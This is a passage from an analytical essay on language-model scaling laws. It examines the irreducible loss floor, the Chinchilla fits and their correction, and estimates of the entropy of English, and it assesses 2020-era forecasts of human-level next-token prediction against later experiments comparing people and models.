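The second route starts from the fact that a model's expected loss exactly equals the entropy of the text plus the divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. If one token follows a certain phrase 75% of the time and another follows it 25% of the time, the entropy is 0.81 bits. A model that gives each token 50% has an average loss of 1 bit, of which 0.19 bits come from its wrong probabilities. More training can remove the 0.19 bits but not the 0.81. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formally describes the floor as the loss of the best possible predictor.

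Nobody knows the true probabilities of ordinary text, so nobody can compute the two parts separately. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* estimated them from the shape of the curve, by fitting

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

where x is model size or compute. The researchers called the constant L∞ the irreducible loss and the rest the reducible loss. They read the first as the entropy of the data and the second as the divergence. This reading assumes that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would model the data perfectly. If it would still miss something, the constant includes that too.

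The method worked well for images. For 8×8-pixel images, the fits to model size and to compute gave floors of 3.12 and 3.13 nats per token. According to the fit to model size, a model with a billion parameters is only about 0.02 nats above the floor, so the curve had visibly flattened and the floor was easy to estimate.

The language curves had not flattened. In the same table of fits, the two laws for language are power laws with no constant term, and the researchers wrote that even the GPT-3 results did not yet allow a meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language. Anyone who wrote a timeline in 2020 therefore had a theory that this entropy sets a floor on the loss, but no fitted value for it.

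The Chinchilla formula supplied a value in 2022. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, it is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

in nats per token. They interpreted the 1.69 as the loss of an ideal predictor, which "should correspond to the entropy of natural text." The second term is the cost of having only N parameters, and the third is the cost of having trained on only D tokens.

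Two years later, researchers at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit for *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from a published chart by reading each point's position and converting its color into a loss. Their best fit was

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

with a standard error of 0.03 on the floor. The original fit turned out to be faulty. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the runs where they should have added them up, and the resulting numbers were so small that the fitting program stopped too early. They confirmed this. They had also rounded the last exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to inflate the data term by about 13% for a typical run.

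### Why the curve leaves the floor uncertain

The next table compares the January 2020 law, which has no floor, with the two Chinchilla fits, using the unrounded constants. Each row assumes 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 2020 law, no floor | Original Chinchilla fit | Epoch AI's fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.61 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.08 | 2.11 | 2.13 |
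| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.71 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.31 | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| no limit | no limit | 0 | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The first two rows are roughly where Hoffmann and colleagues ran their experiments. In those rows, the 2020 law, which approaches zero, stays within about 3% of the two Chinchilla fits, which approach 1.69 and 1.82. The 2020 law comes from other text and another tokenizer, so its exact level means little here, but the comparison shows that a straight line on a logarithmic plot can closely track a curved one over a factor of a hundred in compute. The two Chinchilla fits differ by less than 0.001 nats in the first row. With a trillion parameters, the original fit predicts a loss of 1.79, which is below the 1.82 limit in Epoch AI's fit.

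This happens because a lower floor with a slow decline and a higher floor with a fast decline produce almost the same curve until the runs get close to one of the floors. The original fit has the lower floor and a data exponent of 0.285, while Epoch AI's fit has the higher floor and a data exponent of 0.366.

The published standard error of 0.03 understates the uncertainty because it assumes the form of the curve is correct and describes the variation around a single best fit. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the usual fitting procedure to four sets of training runs, including Epoch AI's reconstruction of the Chinchilla data, and then searched for all other sets of constants that matched the runs at least as closely. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest training run, the highest and lowest estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed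 by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

Some of that spread comes from careless optimization, because the usual procedure had produced fitting errors 2% to 180% above the best possible. But better optimization doesn't remove it. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves whose fitting errors were within 1% of the best possible but whose estimates of the necessary compute differed by a factor of 75. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in the formula, the training setup and the evaluation can also lead to significantly different conclusions.

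A good fit with a constant term, or floor, doesn't prove that the data contain anything unpredictable. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studied networks trained to copy another network's internal activity using only a few features at a time. A large enough autoencoder could copy the activity perfectly, so the researchers expected no floor. Yet their curves fitted much better with one. They suspected that part of the activity has so little structure that the autoencoder improves on it extremely slowly. On pure noise, the exponent was 0.04, compared with 0.26 on activity from GPT-2. Over a limited range, a decline that slow is hard to tell from a constant. If text contains patterns that models learn equally slowly, a fitted floor would include them as if they were unpredictable.

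### What the floor depends on

Even a precise measurement of the floor would apply only to a particular text, tokenization, context length and kind of model.

The image experiments show most clearly that the floor per token depends on how the data is represented, because they used the same pictures at every resolution. The fitted floor was 3.12 nats per token at 8×8 pixels, 2.64 at 16×16 and 2.20 at 32×32. Neighboring pixels resemble each other more at higher resolution, so each one is easier to predict. Cutting text into longer tokens leaves more to predict in each one, so the floor per token rises even though the text hasn't changed.

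The lowest achievable loss also depends on how much preceding text the model is given. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* notes that more preceding text can never increase the uncertainty about the next token, so a longer window can only lower this minimum.

In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured four current models' loss per character at each distance from the start of a document, using tens of thousands of long web documents. At 100 characters, the results lay within Shannon's bounds. The loss was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters, the longest distance measured, whereas Shannon had thought the uncertainty leveled off at about 100. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the models had almost identical losses, despite having different tokenizers.

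To check that the models were detecting real structure in the text, Scheibner and colleagues also counted pairs of characters without using a model. They found weak but measurable correlations between characters thousands of positions apart. Their results are compatible with an old conjecture that the uncertainty per character falls to zero as the preceding text grows without limit, though the decline is much slower than measurements over shorter contexts had suggested. If the conjecture is right, the uncertainty per character in English has a floor above zero only for a given length of context.

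They also found large differences between kinds of writing. Poems were much harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia, and for poems the loss did seem to reach a plateau. Shannon's subjects had also done worse on poetry, and on newspapers and scientific prose. Scheibner and colleagues did not attribute all of these differences to the texts, since a model may predict one genre better simply because it trained on more of it.

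Other recent estimates differ about as much as these dependencies would suggest. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports 2.56 nats per token from a language model and describes this as consistent with Shannon's one bit per character, since modern tokens contain about three or four characters. The result converts to 1.23 bits per character at three characters per token and 0.92 at four, so the agreement is only approximate.

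*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimated the entropy of Project Gutenberg books without a language model. It reduced the text to Shannon's 27 symbols and used repeated strings of characters to obtain an estimate of 0.77 bits per character. The same method gave 0.74 for prose written by GPT-5. These figures are surprisingly low for the method, because strings that recur often enough to count are usually short, and Shannon's lower and upper bounds with the preceding 14 letters known were 1.2 and 2.1 bits.

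### Two values near 1.7

The loss at the 2020 crossing was about 1.7 nats per token, and Chinchilla's floor was 1.69. At 4.3 characters per token, 1.7 nats is 0.57 bits per character, close to Shannon's lower bound of 0.6. Three very different methods seem to give similar results, but that may not mean they all found the entropy of English.

Shannon's 0.6 bits per character was the lower end of a range, not an estimate of the entropy. It applied to a reader who knew 100 letters of a biography without capitals or punctuation, and may not hold under other conditions. GPT-3's loss of about 0.58 bits per character may have been below it. No model could beat a true lower bound on the same text with the same context, but GPT-3 could use about 2,000 tokens of context, or nearly 9,000 characters. Measurements by Scheibner and colleagues show that loss is lower with that much context than with 100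 characters.

The match between the loss at the crossing and Chinchilla's floor is no more certain. The small changes to the inputs in the previous section gave losses at the crossing from 1.49 to 1.77 nats per token, or 0.50 to 0.59 bits per character. Epoch AI's correction raised Chinchilla's floor from 1.69 to 1.82 nats per token. The Chinchilla models also used a different tokenizer, so equal losses per token needn't mean equal losses per character. At 4 characters per token, the original floor is 0.61 bits per character and the corrected one is 0.66. At 4.5, they are 0.54 and 0.58. With this much uncertainty, the values would probably have overlapped even if they measured different things.

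Differences in units also caused confusion. When the Chinchilla paper appeared, at least one forecaster was surprised that the loss could never go below 1.69, having understood that ideal prediction was about 0.7. But the 1.69 is in nats per token, and the 0.7 is in bits per character. When converted to bits per character, the Chinchilla floor is below 0.7.

### How able a model near the floor would be

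With a precise estimate of the floor, a forecaster could calculate how much of the loss better models could still remove, but not what those models would gain by removing it. Gopher was 0.27 nats above the floor and Chinchilla 0.23 with the original constants, or 0.18 and 0.16 with Epoch AI's. Chinchilla did clearly better than Gopher on exam questions, but a forecaster could not use either formula to predict by how much, or to predict the score of a model 0.05 nats above the floor.

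The remaining gap between a model's loss and the entropy of text may matter more than its size suggests. Because image models kept improving at classification as their loss neared its floor, the OpenAI researchers concluded that important information about meaning "may lie in the 'last few bits'". Nobody in 2020 had measured which abilities language models would gain by closing this gap.

A model can be useful before its loss reaches the floor set by the entropy of text, and reaching that floor would not make it perfect. The floor exists because an author could have continued a sentence in several good ways. A model that can't tell which one the author chose can still write a good one itself. A perfect predictor of web text would also reproduce the mistakes in it as often as people make them, because that minimizes the loss.

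## Extrapolating to human-level prediction

Forecasters in 2020 did not know how low the loss on text could go, but many cared more about the loss at which a model predicts text as well as a person does. People draw on everything they know when they guess how a sentence will continue, so a model that guesses equally well might need to know and reason about as much as they do. If so, human-level prediction would indicate human-level ability, and the GPT-3 curve would give the compute needed to reach it.

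The calculation needs a figure for human performance in the same units as the curve and on the same kind of text. Nobody had one, so forecasters used substitutes, some of which put human performance above GPT-3's and others below it.

### Where a person would fall on the curve

Later in 2020, a forecaster studying GPT-3's loss curves asked where a person would fall on them. Branwen had described GPT-2 as near human level, a remark that no longer appears in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The forecaster took this to mean that he himself would predict internet text about as well as GPT-2 and much worse than GPT-3. As a result, he expected human-level AI somewhat later than he had before.

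He had worried that predicting text as well as a person might require human-level general intelligence, so some successor to GPT-3 would have to acquire it to reach a human score. But he reasoned that if GPT-3, which clearly lacked general intelligence, already beat people at prediction, then predicting that well didn't require it, and even much larger versions might stay incompetent at important things.

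Branwen accepted this reasoning. He had argued that text draws on logic, cause and effect, and knowledge of the world, so a model can match people at prediction only by learning these about as well as people do. GPT-3 had not learned them that well, so he conceded that his argument would be wrong if GPT-3's loss equaled a person's. That would mean a model could reach a human score by doing very well on the easier parts of text. But he thought GPT-3 was still substantially worse than people at prediction.

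The most definite comparison in circulation came from a presentation by Steve Omohundro, who gave perplexities of 20.5 for GPT-3 and 12 for people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) traced both numbers in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. Both are perplexities per word, but on different collections of text. The more serious problem is that the 12 was extrapolated rather than measured. In 2017, Shen and colleagues asked people to rate sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human). They scored each of several language models by dividing the number of 3s by the number of 0s, fitted a cubic curve relating these scores to the models' perplexities, and extended it far beyond their best model to get a perplexity for people.

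### From LAMBADA to 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute

Branwen found only one test, the last-word test LAMBADA, that seemed to allow comparing GPT-2 and GPT-3 with people. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6, and GPT-3 had 3.0 without solved examples in the prompt and 1.92 with them. OpenAI had put human perplexity at 1 to 2 in a blog post without giving a source. Branwen suspected this was a guess based on how the test was made, since its creators kept only passages for which two people had independently supplied the right word.

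From these figures he concluded that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a person. He then carried the ratio over to ordinary text:

1. GPT-3's loss on the fitted curve is 1.73 nats per token, so a person's would be about 0.86.
2. Setting 2.57 × C^(−0.048) equal to 0.86 gives C = (2.57/0.86)^(1/0.048), or about 8 billion PF-days.
3. GPT-3 used 3,640 PF-days, so a model that predicts as well as a person would need about 2.2 million times as much compute, or 7 × 10²⁹ operations.

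Branwen first estimated the date by assuming that the compute used in the largest AI projects would keep doubling every 3.4 months. The 22 doublings he counted would take 6.3 years, which gave a date of 2027. He also estimated a date from cost. If GPT-3 cost about $5 million in early 2020, the human-level model would have cost on the order of $10 trillion then. He used another study's estimate that the cost of a given level of performance halves every 16 months. At that rate, the model's cost would fall to $1 billion after about 18 years, in 2038.

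The dates are eleven years apart mainly because the first route puts no limit on spending. Even if costs fell at the rate Branwen used for the second route, the 2027 run would cost around $400 billion. He himself called the extrapolation irresponsible, and he thought results like this were a good reason to expect the 3.4-month trend to break down soon.

The weakest step comes earlier, in taking "twice" to refer to loss rather than perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so halving it always lowers the loss by 0.69 nats. If GPT-3's perplexity on ordinary text were twice a person's, the person's loss would be 1.04 nats rather than 0.86, and matching it would take about 42,000 times GPT-3's compute instead of 2.2 million. Taking the ratio of losses on LAMBADA doesn't help either. A human perplexity of 1 is a loss of zero, which no model can match, while a human perplexity of 2 is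 a loss of 0.69, slightly above the 0.65 that GPT-3 had already reached when given examples. The range OpenAI gave for human perplexity is therefore compatible with any answer from GPT-3 having already matched people to no model ever matching them.

Branwen's mix-up of bits and nats doesn't affect the calculation, because 1.73 and 0.86 are both in nats, but it does make human level seem closer than it is. GPT-3's loss was only about a quarter lower than GPT-2's, not half as Branwen wrote, so getting from 1.73 to 0.86 takes about two and a half more reductions of that proportion rather than one. On the fitted curve, each one requires about 360 times the compute.

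### How much depends on the target

Because the exponent is small, a slight change in the assumed human loss greatly changes the compute required. The next table applies Branwen's two routes to four possible targets, counting the doublings exactly. The conversion to bits per character uses 4.3 characters per token.

| Assumed human loss (nats per token) | Bits per character | Compute, as a multiple of GPT-3's | Date if compute doubles every 3.4 months | Date when the run costs $1 billion |
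|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 20 | 2021 | 2020 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 2,100 | 2023 | 2024 |
| 1.0 | 0.34 | 95,000 | 2025 | 2032 |
| 0.86 | 0.29 | 2.2 million | 2026 | 2038 |

Lowering the target by 10% multiplies the compute needed by about nine, which adds eleven months to the first route and more than four years to the second. The choice of curve matters much less over this range. The January 2020 compute law gives 1.8 million, and the GPT-3 fit gives 2.2 million. A law with a floor would change the result more. If the original Chinchilla formula's floor of 1.69 nats applied to GPT-3's text and tokens, no amount of compute would reach any of the four targets.

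A deeper problem is that every target in the second column is below Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits per character. Nobody had measured people predicting text that well. A person with much more context than Shannon's 100 letters might do better, but a loss of 0.29 bits per character would be less than half his lower bound.

Another forecaster objected that Branwen had taken the gap between GPT-3 and people from LAMBADA but assumed it would close only as fast as the loss on ordinary text was falling. The loss on LAMBADA was falling much faster. On this test it really had halved, from 2.15 nats for GPT-2 to 1.10 for GPT-3, both without examples. The forecaster added that Branwen had ignored the expected change in the scaling law beyond the crossing point and had given no source for the human figure.

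His alternative summary was that, if progress continued at the existing pace, about 10²⁷ operations, or about 3,200 times GPT-3's compute, might bring models down to the error rate of paid online workers on the tests most like next-word prediction. If progress on LAMBADA slowed to the pace seen on ordinary text, it would take about 10³⁰ operations, which is a thousand times more and close to Branwen's figure.

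These figures appeared in an argument about whether a trillion times more compute, or twelve orders of magnitude, would be enough for transformative AI using the ideas of 2020. The forecaster who made the argument first put the probability at 90% and later at 80%. A trillion times GPT-3's compute is about 3 × 10³⁵ operations, far above both estimates, so the disagreement between 10²⁷ and 10³⁰ hardly affects that question, though it matters a great deal for forecasting a date in the 2020s or 2030s. A critic objected that the argument's examples described what developers would spend the compute on but not what abilities it would bring. Placing human-level prediction within that range of compute doesn't answer the objection unless matching people at prediction brings those abilities.

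### The case that GPT-3 was already past it

FactorialCode, a pseudonymous contributor, reached a very different answer to the same question. FactorialCode assumed four characters per token and converted GPT-3's loss to 0.62 bits per character. A later refinement of Shannon's guessing experiment had produced a range of 0.65 to 1.10 for the lower bound, and FactorialCode guessed that the true human figure was between 0.8 and 1.0, which would put GPT-3 well past human level.

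FactorialCode also suggested how this could be true of a model that seemed much less capable than a person. Much of the uncertainty in text comes from small regularities in wording that people ignore because they have little to do with what people care about. GPT-3 could gain more from learning these regularities thoroughly than it lost by failing to capture what a passage was about. It had also learned something about almost every subject, which would help it predict names and facts that most readers could not guess.

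The comparison is rough because the human figures come from tests on printed English, mostly with one or two volunteers at a time, while GPT-3's loss comes from text that is mostly web pages. But the units are right, and assuming 4.3 characters per token instead of four strengthens the conclusion.

Branwen's own essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, supports FactorialCode. It puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character. At 4.3 characters per token, that is 2.09 nats per token, which is higher than GPT-3's loss. The fitted GPT-3 curve reaches that loss at about 77 PF-days, roughly a fiftieth of the compute GPT-3 used. But the essay also gives a human level of 0.86 nats per token, which would take about a hundred million times as much compute to reach on the same curve.

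The 0.7 was also an estimate rather than a measurement. When a reader asked about its source, Branwen said he had looked at published estimates, including the low end of Shannon's range at 0.6, an extrapolated entropy of 0.8, and several upper bounds as low as 1.3. He rounded down because he thought such experiments underestimate how well people predict text. They use a few formal genres, give subjects little training, and leave out passages built from riddles or complicated chains of cause and effect. He added that 0.6 would not shock him.

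His complaint about the experiments is reasonable, and people might well do better against a model on text full of riddles. But the curve describes loss on ordinary text, where riddles are rare, so it shouldn't be compared with a human figure meant for harder text. The 0.6 and 0.8 are also estimates of how predictable English is, and so of the best a person could possibly do. Cover and King's betting experiment measured how well people did, and the result was about 1.3 bits per character. At 4.3 characters per token, that is 3.9 nats per token, far worse than GPT-2.

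### Testing people and models on the same text

The dispute could have ended sooner if someone had tested people on the same text as the models. Shlegeris and colleagues, most of them then at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, did this in 2022. Their first account of the work, the blog post *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, acknowledged that FactorialCode had already made a similar claim on the forum LessWrong. They thought a direct comparison was worth making because people were still claiming the opposite.

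In the first experiment, players saw the start of a random passage from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and typed the single token they thought most likely to come next. After each guess, the website showed the correct token and the player guessed the one after it. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses in total. Some were staff or advisers of the laboratory, and others were recruited from a Facebook group at $30 an hour.

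The players were right 29% of the time. On the same text, GPT-3 was right 56% of the time (the blog post had reported 49%), and GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help the players. Seven of them made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

Part of the gap may come from how the text was split into tokens. Models learn how the tokenizer splits words in training, but the players had to learn it as they played. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only the tokens that are complete words, 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell how much of the reduction came from removing this unfair difficulty and how much from removing rare proper names, which models know better than people do.

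The share of correct first guesses is also not what the scaling laws describe. A person might guess wrong half the time and still have a low loss, by giving the right token a good share of the probability. Measuring a person's loss directly would mean asking for the probabilities of some 50,000 tokens, so the second experiment used comparisons. If h(x) is the probability a person gives to token x, and y is the token that really came next, then

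h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x)/h(y)]

with the sum running over every token x in the vocabulary, including y. Suppose only three words could follow "It was raining, so she," and a person thinks "took" is twice as likely as "grabbed" and four times as likely as "found." The ratios are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, so the person's probability for "took" is 1/1.75, or 57%. The person never had to state it.

Most tokens contribute almost nothing to the sum, so the researchers sampled the alternatives from GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. This selects likely tokens more often than unlikely ones, and the researchers corrected for that by dividing each ratio by the probability the model gave to the sampled token.

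A player who knew that one of the two tokens came from a language model could try to spot the model's token instead of judging the text, and a player who couldn't tell them apart might answer 50% every time. The researchers designed the scoring so that a player would get the most points, on average, by ignoring where the tokens came from and reporting how likely each one was.

Fifty-four people made 1,640 comparisons. Their estimated perplexity was higher than that of GPT-2 small. According to the blog post, people did worse than even a two-layer model with only 14 million parameters, which the researchers had trained as a minimal example.

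This ranking is more trustworthy than any single human number that the method gives, because its errors run in both directions:

- With only about ten proposals for each passage, the method usually misses unlikely tokens that would have added a lot to the sum, so it makes the loss of both people and models look too low. In tests on models whose true loss the researchers knew, the error reached about half a bit with forty proposals.
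- People are bad at stating probabilities, some found the scoring confusing, and the website offered only eleven answers between 1% and 99%. These make people look worse than they may be at the underlying task. The researchers rounded the models' answers in the same way for comparison.
- The test covered only 120 positions in the text, and the method treats all the participants as if they shared one set of probabilities.

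The estimated human perplexity was above Shannon's range, which is roughly 7 to 60 per token at 4.5 characters per token. Buck and colleagues thought this was partly because their subjects were poorly calibrated, and that Shannon's two subjects may have been more skilled or better practiced. So the study ranks people below small models at prediction, but it doesn't give a human loss to plot on the GPT-3 curve.

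Earlier experiments are consistent with the first result. Shlegeris and colleagues cite a neuroscience study by Goldstein and colleagues in which fifty people, pooled, correctly guessed 28% of the words in a podcast transcript, compared with 36% for GPT-2. In 1997, Owens and colleagues asked eight people to fill in missing words, and they were right 26% of the time, even though they could see the words that came afterward.

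Researchers since then have mostly asked how models and people differ as predictors, rather than which does better. One difference is memory, since a model can access every word in its context exactly, unlike a person who sees each word only briefly. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023), 100 people read transcripts of spoken stories, shown at 0.4 seconds a word, and tried to predict the next word at certain points. They knew that the text would repeat, though not where, and when it did, their performance diverged from the model's.

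*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) examines the difference through reading, where psychologists use models' probabilities to explain how people read a text word by word. As models predicted better, their probabilities at first matched the human data more closely, but beyond a certain accuracy the match got worse. The proposed reason is again that models remember far more than people do, both of their training data and of the passage in front of them. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) starts from a similar finding, that people's choices when completing sentences differ meaningfully from models' probabilities. Models reached a human score with a different mixture of strengths, without first coming to predict the way people do.

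### Whether parity marks a threshold

By 2019, GPT-2 could probably predict web text better than people could, but it still wrote worse than they did. Shlegeris and colleagues attribute this to prediction demanding more than writing does. A person can write a coherent passage by finding one reasonable way to continue it, but a model predicting a passage must assign the right probability to every plausible continuation. That includes choices as small as "big" or "large", and it requires learning the habits of thousands of different authors. A model trained on prediction therefore spends much of its capacity on things that nobody would notice in its writing.

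One critic of the study thought it was misleading to call such models superhuman at language modeling. If engineers trained a robot to play tennis by imitating human players, he argued, people would call it human-level when it played as well as a human, even if it had long been better than humans at predicting a player's next muscle movement. He proposed testing whether judges could tell long passages written by a model from passages written by people.

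Others replied that passage length was not the issue. The log-probability a model gives to an article is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the tokens, so a model that beats people token by token also beats them on whole articles. But this sum measures how well the model predicts what people write, while the critic wanted to know how likely people would be to write what the model produces. A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, because it may give a sensible probability to every sentence a person writes and still give some probability to sentences no person would write. Those sentences appear when the model writes at length.

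Prediction also arguably demands more intelligence than writing does. A hash function turns text into a scrambled code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can write a page of codes, each followed by the text it came from, but predicting the texts from the codes would require breaking the function. Much ordinary writing is harder to predict than to write, though to a lesser degree. The results section of a scientific paper, for example, reports experimental findings that its author did not have to foresee.

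This argument is sound, but it applies only to perfect prediction. It shows that text contains problems that no person can solve, so people are far from perfect predictors too. A model can match their average without solving any of those problems. It can make up for failures on hard passages with better knowledge of names, spelling and style, as FactorialCode had suggested.

Based on evidence from 2022, human parity at next-token prediction does not mark a threshold of general ability. Models passed it before the 2020 exchange took place, and nothing special happened when they did. Branwen claimed that predicting as well as people do requires human understanding. That claim fails by the test he set, which was whether GPT-3 could predict as well as people without reasoning as well as they do. His claim about ideal prediction remains untested because no model has come close enough to that level.

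The pessimistic conclusion, that a superhuman score from GPT-3 would mean lasting blind spots in its successors, doesn't follow either. The forecaster who asked the question had feared this, or perhaps hoped for it. But Chinchilla, which was further past human level than Gopher on most kinds of text, also did better on exam questions. Models kept gaining abilities as their loss fell below a person's. 2027 and 2038 were dates for reaching a number that Branwen had derived from a guess about LAMBADA, and neither a person's performance nor a model's usefulness was known to change at that number.

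## What a small fall in average loss can hide

Models kept gaining abilities after they became better than people at predicting text, so forecasters needed another way to interpret the loss curve. This is hard because the loss averages over every token in a test text, and a skill that people would pay for may affect very few of those tokens.

Suppose a model learns a skill that helps it predict one token in 100,000, such as the last line of a certain kind of proof. Its loss on those tokens falls by 3 nats, so the probability it gives to the right token rises twentyfold, for instance from 4% to 80%. Its average loss falls by 3/100,000, or 0.00003 nats. Doubling GPT-3's compute lowers the loss on the fitted curve by about 0.057 nats, nearly 2,000 times as much. Adding 0.04% to GPT-3's compute would lower the loss by about as much as the new skill does.

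Nobody could see such a change in a loss curve, because the random variation between training runs, about 0.02 nats, is more than 600 times as large. But the 660 million held-out tokens that Kaplan and colleagues used would include about 6,600 that depend on the skill, and the average loss on those would fall by 3 nats. Someone who knew which tokens to check could easily see the improvement.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, but most of the average came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, to which the model had given a probability of 3% or less. Some of these tokens are hard because they call for knowledge or reasoning that the model lacks. Others, such as a stranger's surname,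 may be impossible for anyone to predict, and the average does not distinguish between the two kinds.

### The last bits

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen argued that these tiny gains are the valuable ones. He described training as a series of stages and gave a rough loss for each, in bits per character. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits. The loss falls to around 5 when the model learns which letters are common, to 3 or 4 when it learns words and punctuation, and to just under 3 when it learns which words occur together. At around 2 bits, its sentences begin to make sense. Each further reduction takes more training but matters more to a reader.

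One of Branwen's examples is a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that can't match pronouns to gender has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss on the sentence. Branwen put the increase at under 0.02 bits per character. His full sentence has 73 characters, so the exact figure is 1/73, or about 0.014. Any reader would notice the mistake, but it adds even less to the average loss over ordinary text, because most sentences don't contain such a choice. Branwen estimated that failing to keep track, over ten sentences, of whether somebody is alive adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

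He concluded that the last reductions in loss require the deepest understanding. Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and style, he argued, it can avoid its remaining errors only by understanding cause and effect, people's motives or logic. He compared this to human lives. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug of tea without dropping it, and people differ mostly in a few rare decisions, any one of which might send them to jail.

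Branwen thought the logic of this argument was impeccable but had never found it convincing. Researchers had already described algorithms that could solve any problem on an impossibly large computer, and learning to reason from prediction might be just as impractical. The relevant patterns might be so rare that learning them would take more text than exists. Models might have to be 100 orders of magnitude larger, or might need a different architecture to learn abstraction. Or they might keep absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him that the method worked and had only needed more compute and data than anyone had been willing to risk.

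### Whether abilities arrive fast enough

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who signs as nost, was not persuaded. nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, divided the enthusiasts' case into four claims:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss by adding compute and data, without new ideas.
2. The loss might fall all the way to the entropy of text, though there was little evidence about where it would stop.
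3. A model that captured every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities. It would be able to write a textbook on advanced mathematics, or play every part in a debate between leading economists.
4. Lowering the loss makes models more capable fast enough to matter.

He accepted the first three and doubted the fourth. The scaling laws are relevant to the next few years if making a model noticeably more capable takes ten times the compute, but not if it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times, even if the other three claims are true. He also described an extreme case in which most of the abilities people associate with human-level AI come with the last sliver of loss above the entropy of text. That sliver might be so small that telling it from sampling noise would take a vastly larger test text. Branwen's own examples make this easier to imagine, because in them the errors that take more understanding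 to avoid add less to the average loss.

The enthusiasts' main evidence for the fourth claim was that GPT-3 was clearly more capable than GPT-2. But nost thought few-shot tests were a poor way to establish this. A score depends on both whether the model can identify the intended task and whether it can do it, and larger models are better at both. The researcher janus had found that when GPT-3 failed to translate French without examples, its output often wasn't an attempt at translation at all. A hundred pairs of sentences can't teach a model French, so the examples must have helped mainly by making the request clear.

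On most tasks, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had been trained further on each task. Either GPT-3 could do far more than the tests showed, or its extra size had added little. To find out which, nost wanted researchers to train large models further on the tasks too, which he compared to putting food at the end of a maze.

He himself thought that scale mainly makes existing skills more reliable, and he based this partly on how the loss works. Raising the probability of the right token from 1% to 2% lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, while raising it from 50% to 51% lowers it by only 0.02. Training therefore rewards a model most for fixing its worst weaknesses, so it should become passable at all skills before it excels at any of them.

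OpenAI had reported that models with 100 million parameters predict George Washington for every American president, and that models with 3 billion get the order right. To check this, nost gave GPT-2 models a chronological list of the presidents and looked at their predictions for each name. The smaller models gave the right name a low probability, but it was often among their ten most likely predictions. A test that counted only the top prediction would have missed this and made the later improvement look more sudden than it was.

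But janus pointed out that better reliability can itself produce a jump. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 0.003% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. If each step is a single token with one right answer, going from 99% to 99.9% lowers the loss on those tokens by just 0.009 nats.

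This argument was new to nost. He replied that writing a passage also takes many steps, yet the quality of models' writing improves smoothly. But he accepted that for any task with many steps, there must be a range where small gains in accuracy make a large difference. A model might therefore go from useless to dependable at a task without learning anything nost would have called a new skill.

He published his July draft in November 2021, with notes saying that he no longer fully endorsed all of it. One note concerned BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests that he hadn't known about when he wrote that scale almost never "flips a switch". Its organizers had presented preliminary results in May, including two tasks on which scores rose smoothly and two on which they jumped at around 100 billion parameters. The total score across all tasks also began to rise faster at about that size,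 though nost noted that this depends on which tasks the collection contains. The jumps are evidence against his view that abilities improve gradually, but they don't make abilities easier to predict from the loss curve.

### Smooth curves made of steps

Branwen agreed that the loss is a poor guide to which abilities a model has, although he expected much more from scaling. In late 2021 he argued with people who thought GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of an otherwise regular trend. He said that a loss of 0.80 bits per character on a standard test text does not in itself explain why a model at that level is useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless.

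He suggested that the smooth curve is the sum of hundreds or thousands of S-shaped curves (sigmoids), one for each thing that models learn. Models learn each one slowly at first, then rapidly, then slowly again. The total looks smooth because the rapid stretches come at different times. One reply was that most practical measures would probably still follow the loss closely, as human ratings of a Google chatbot had.

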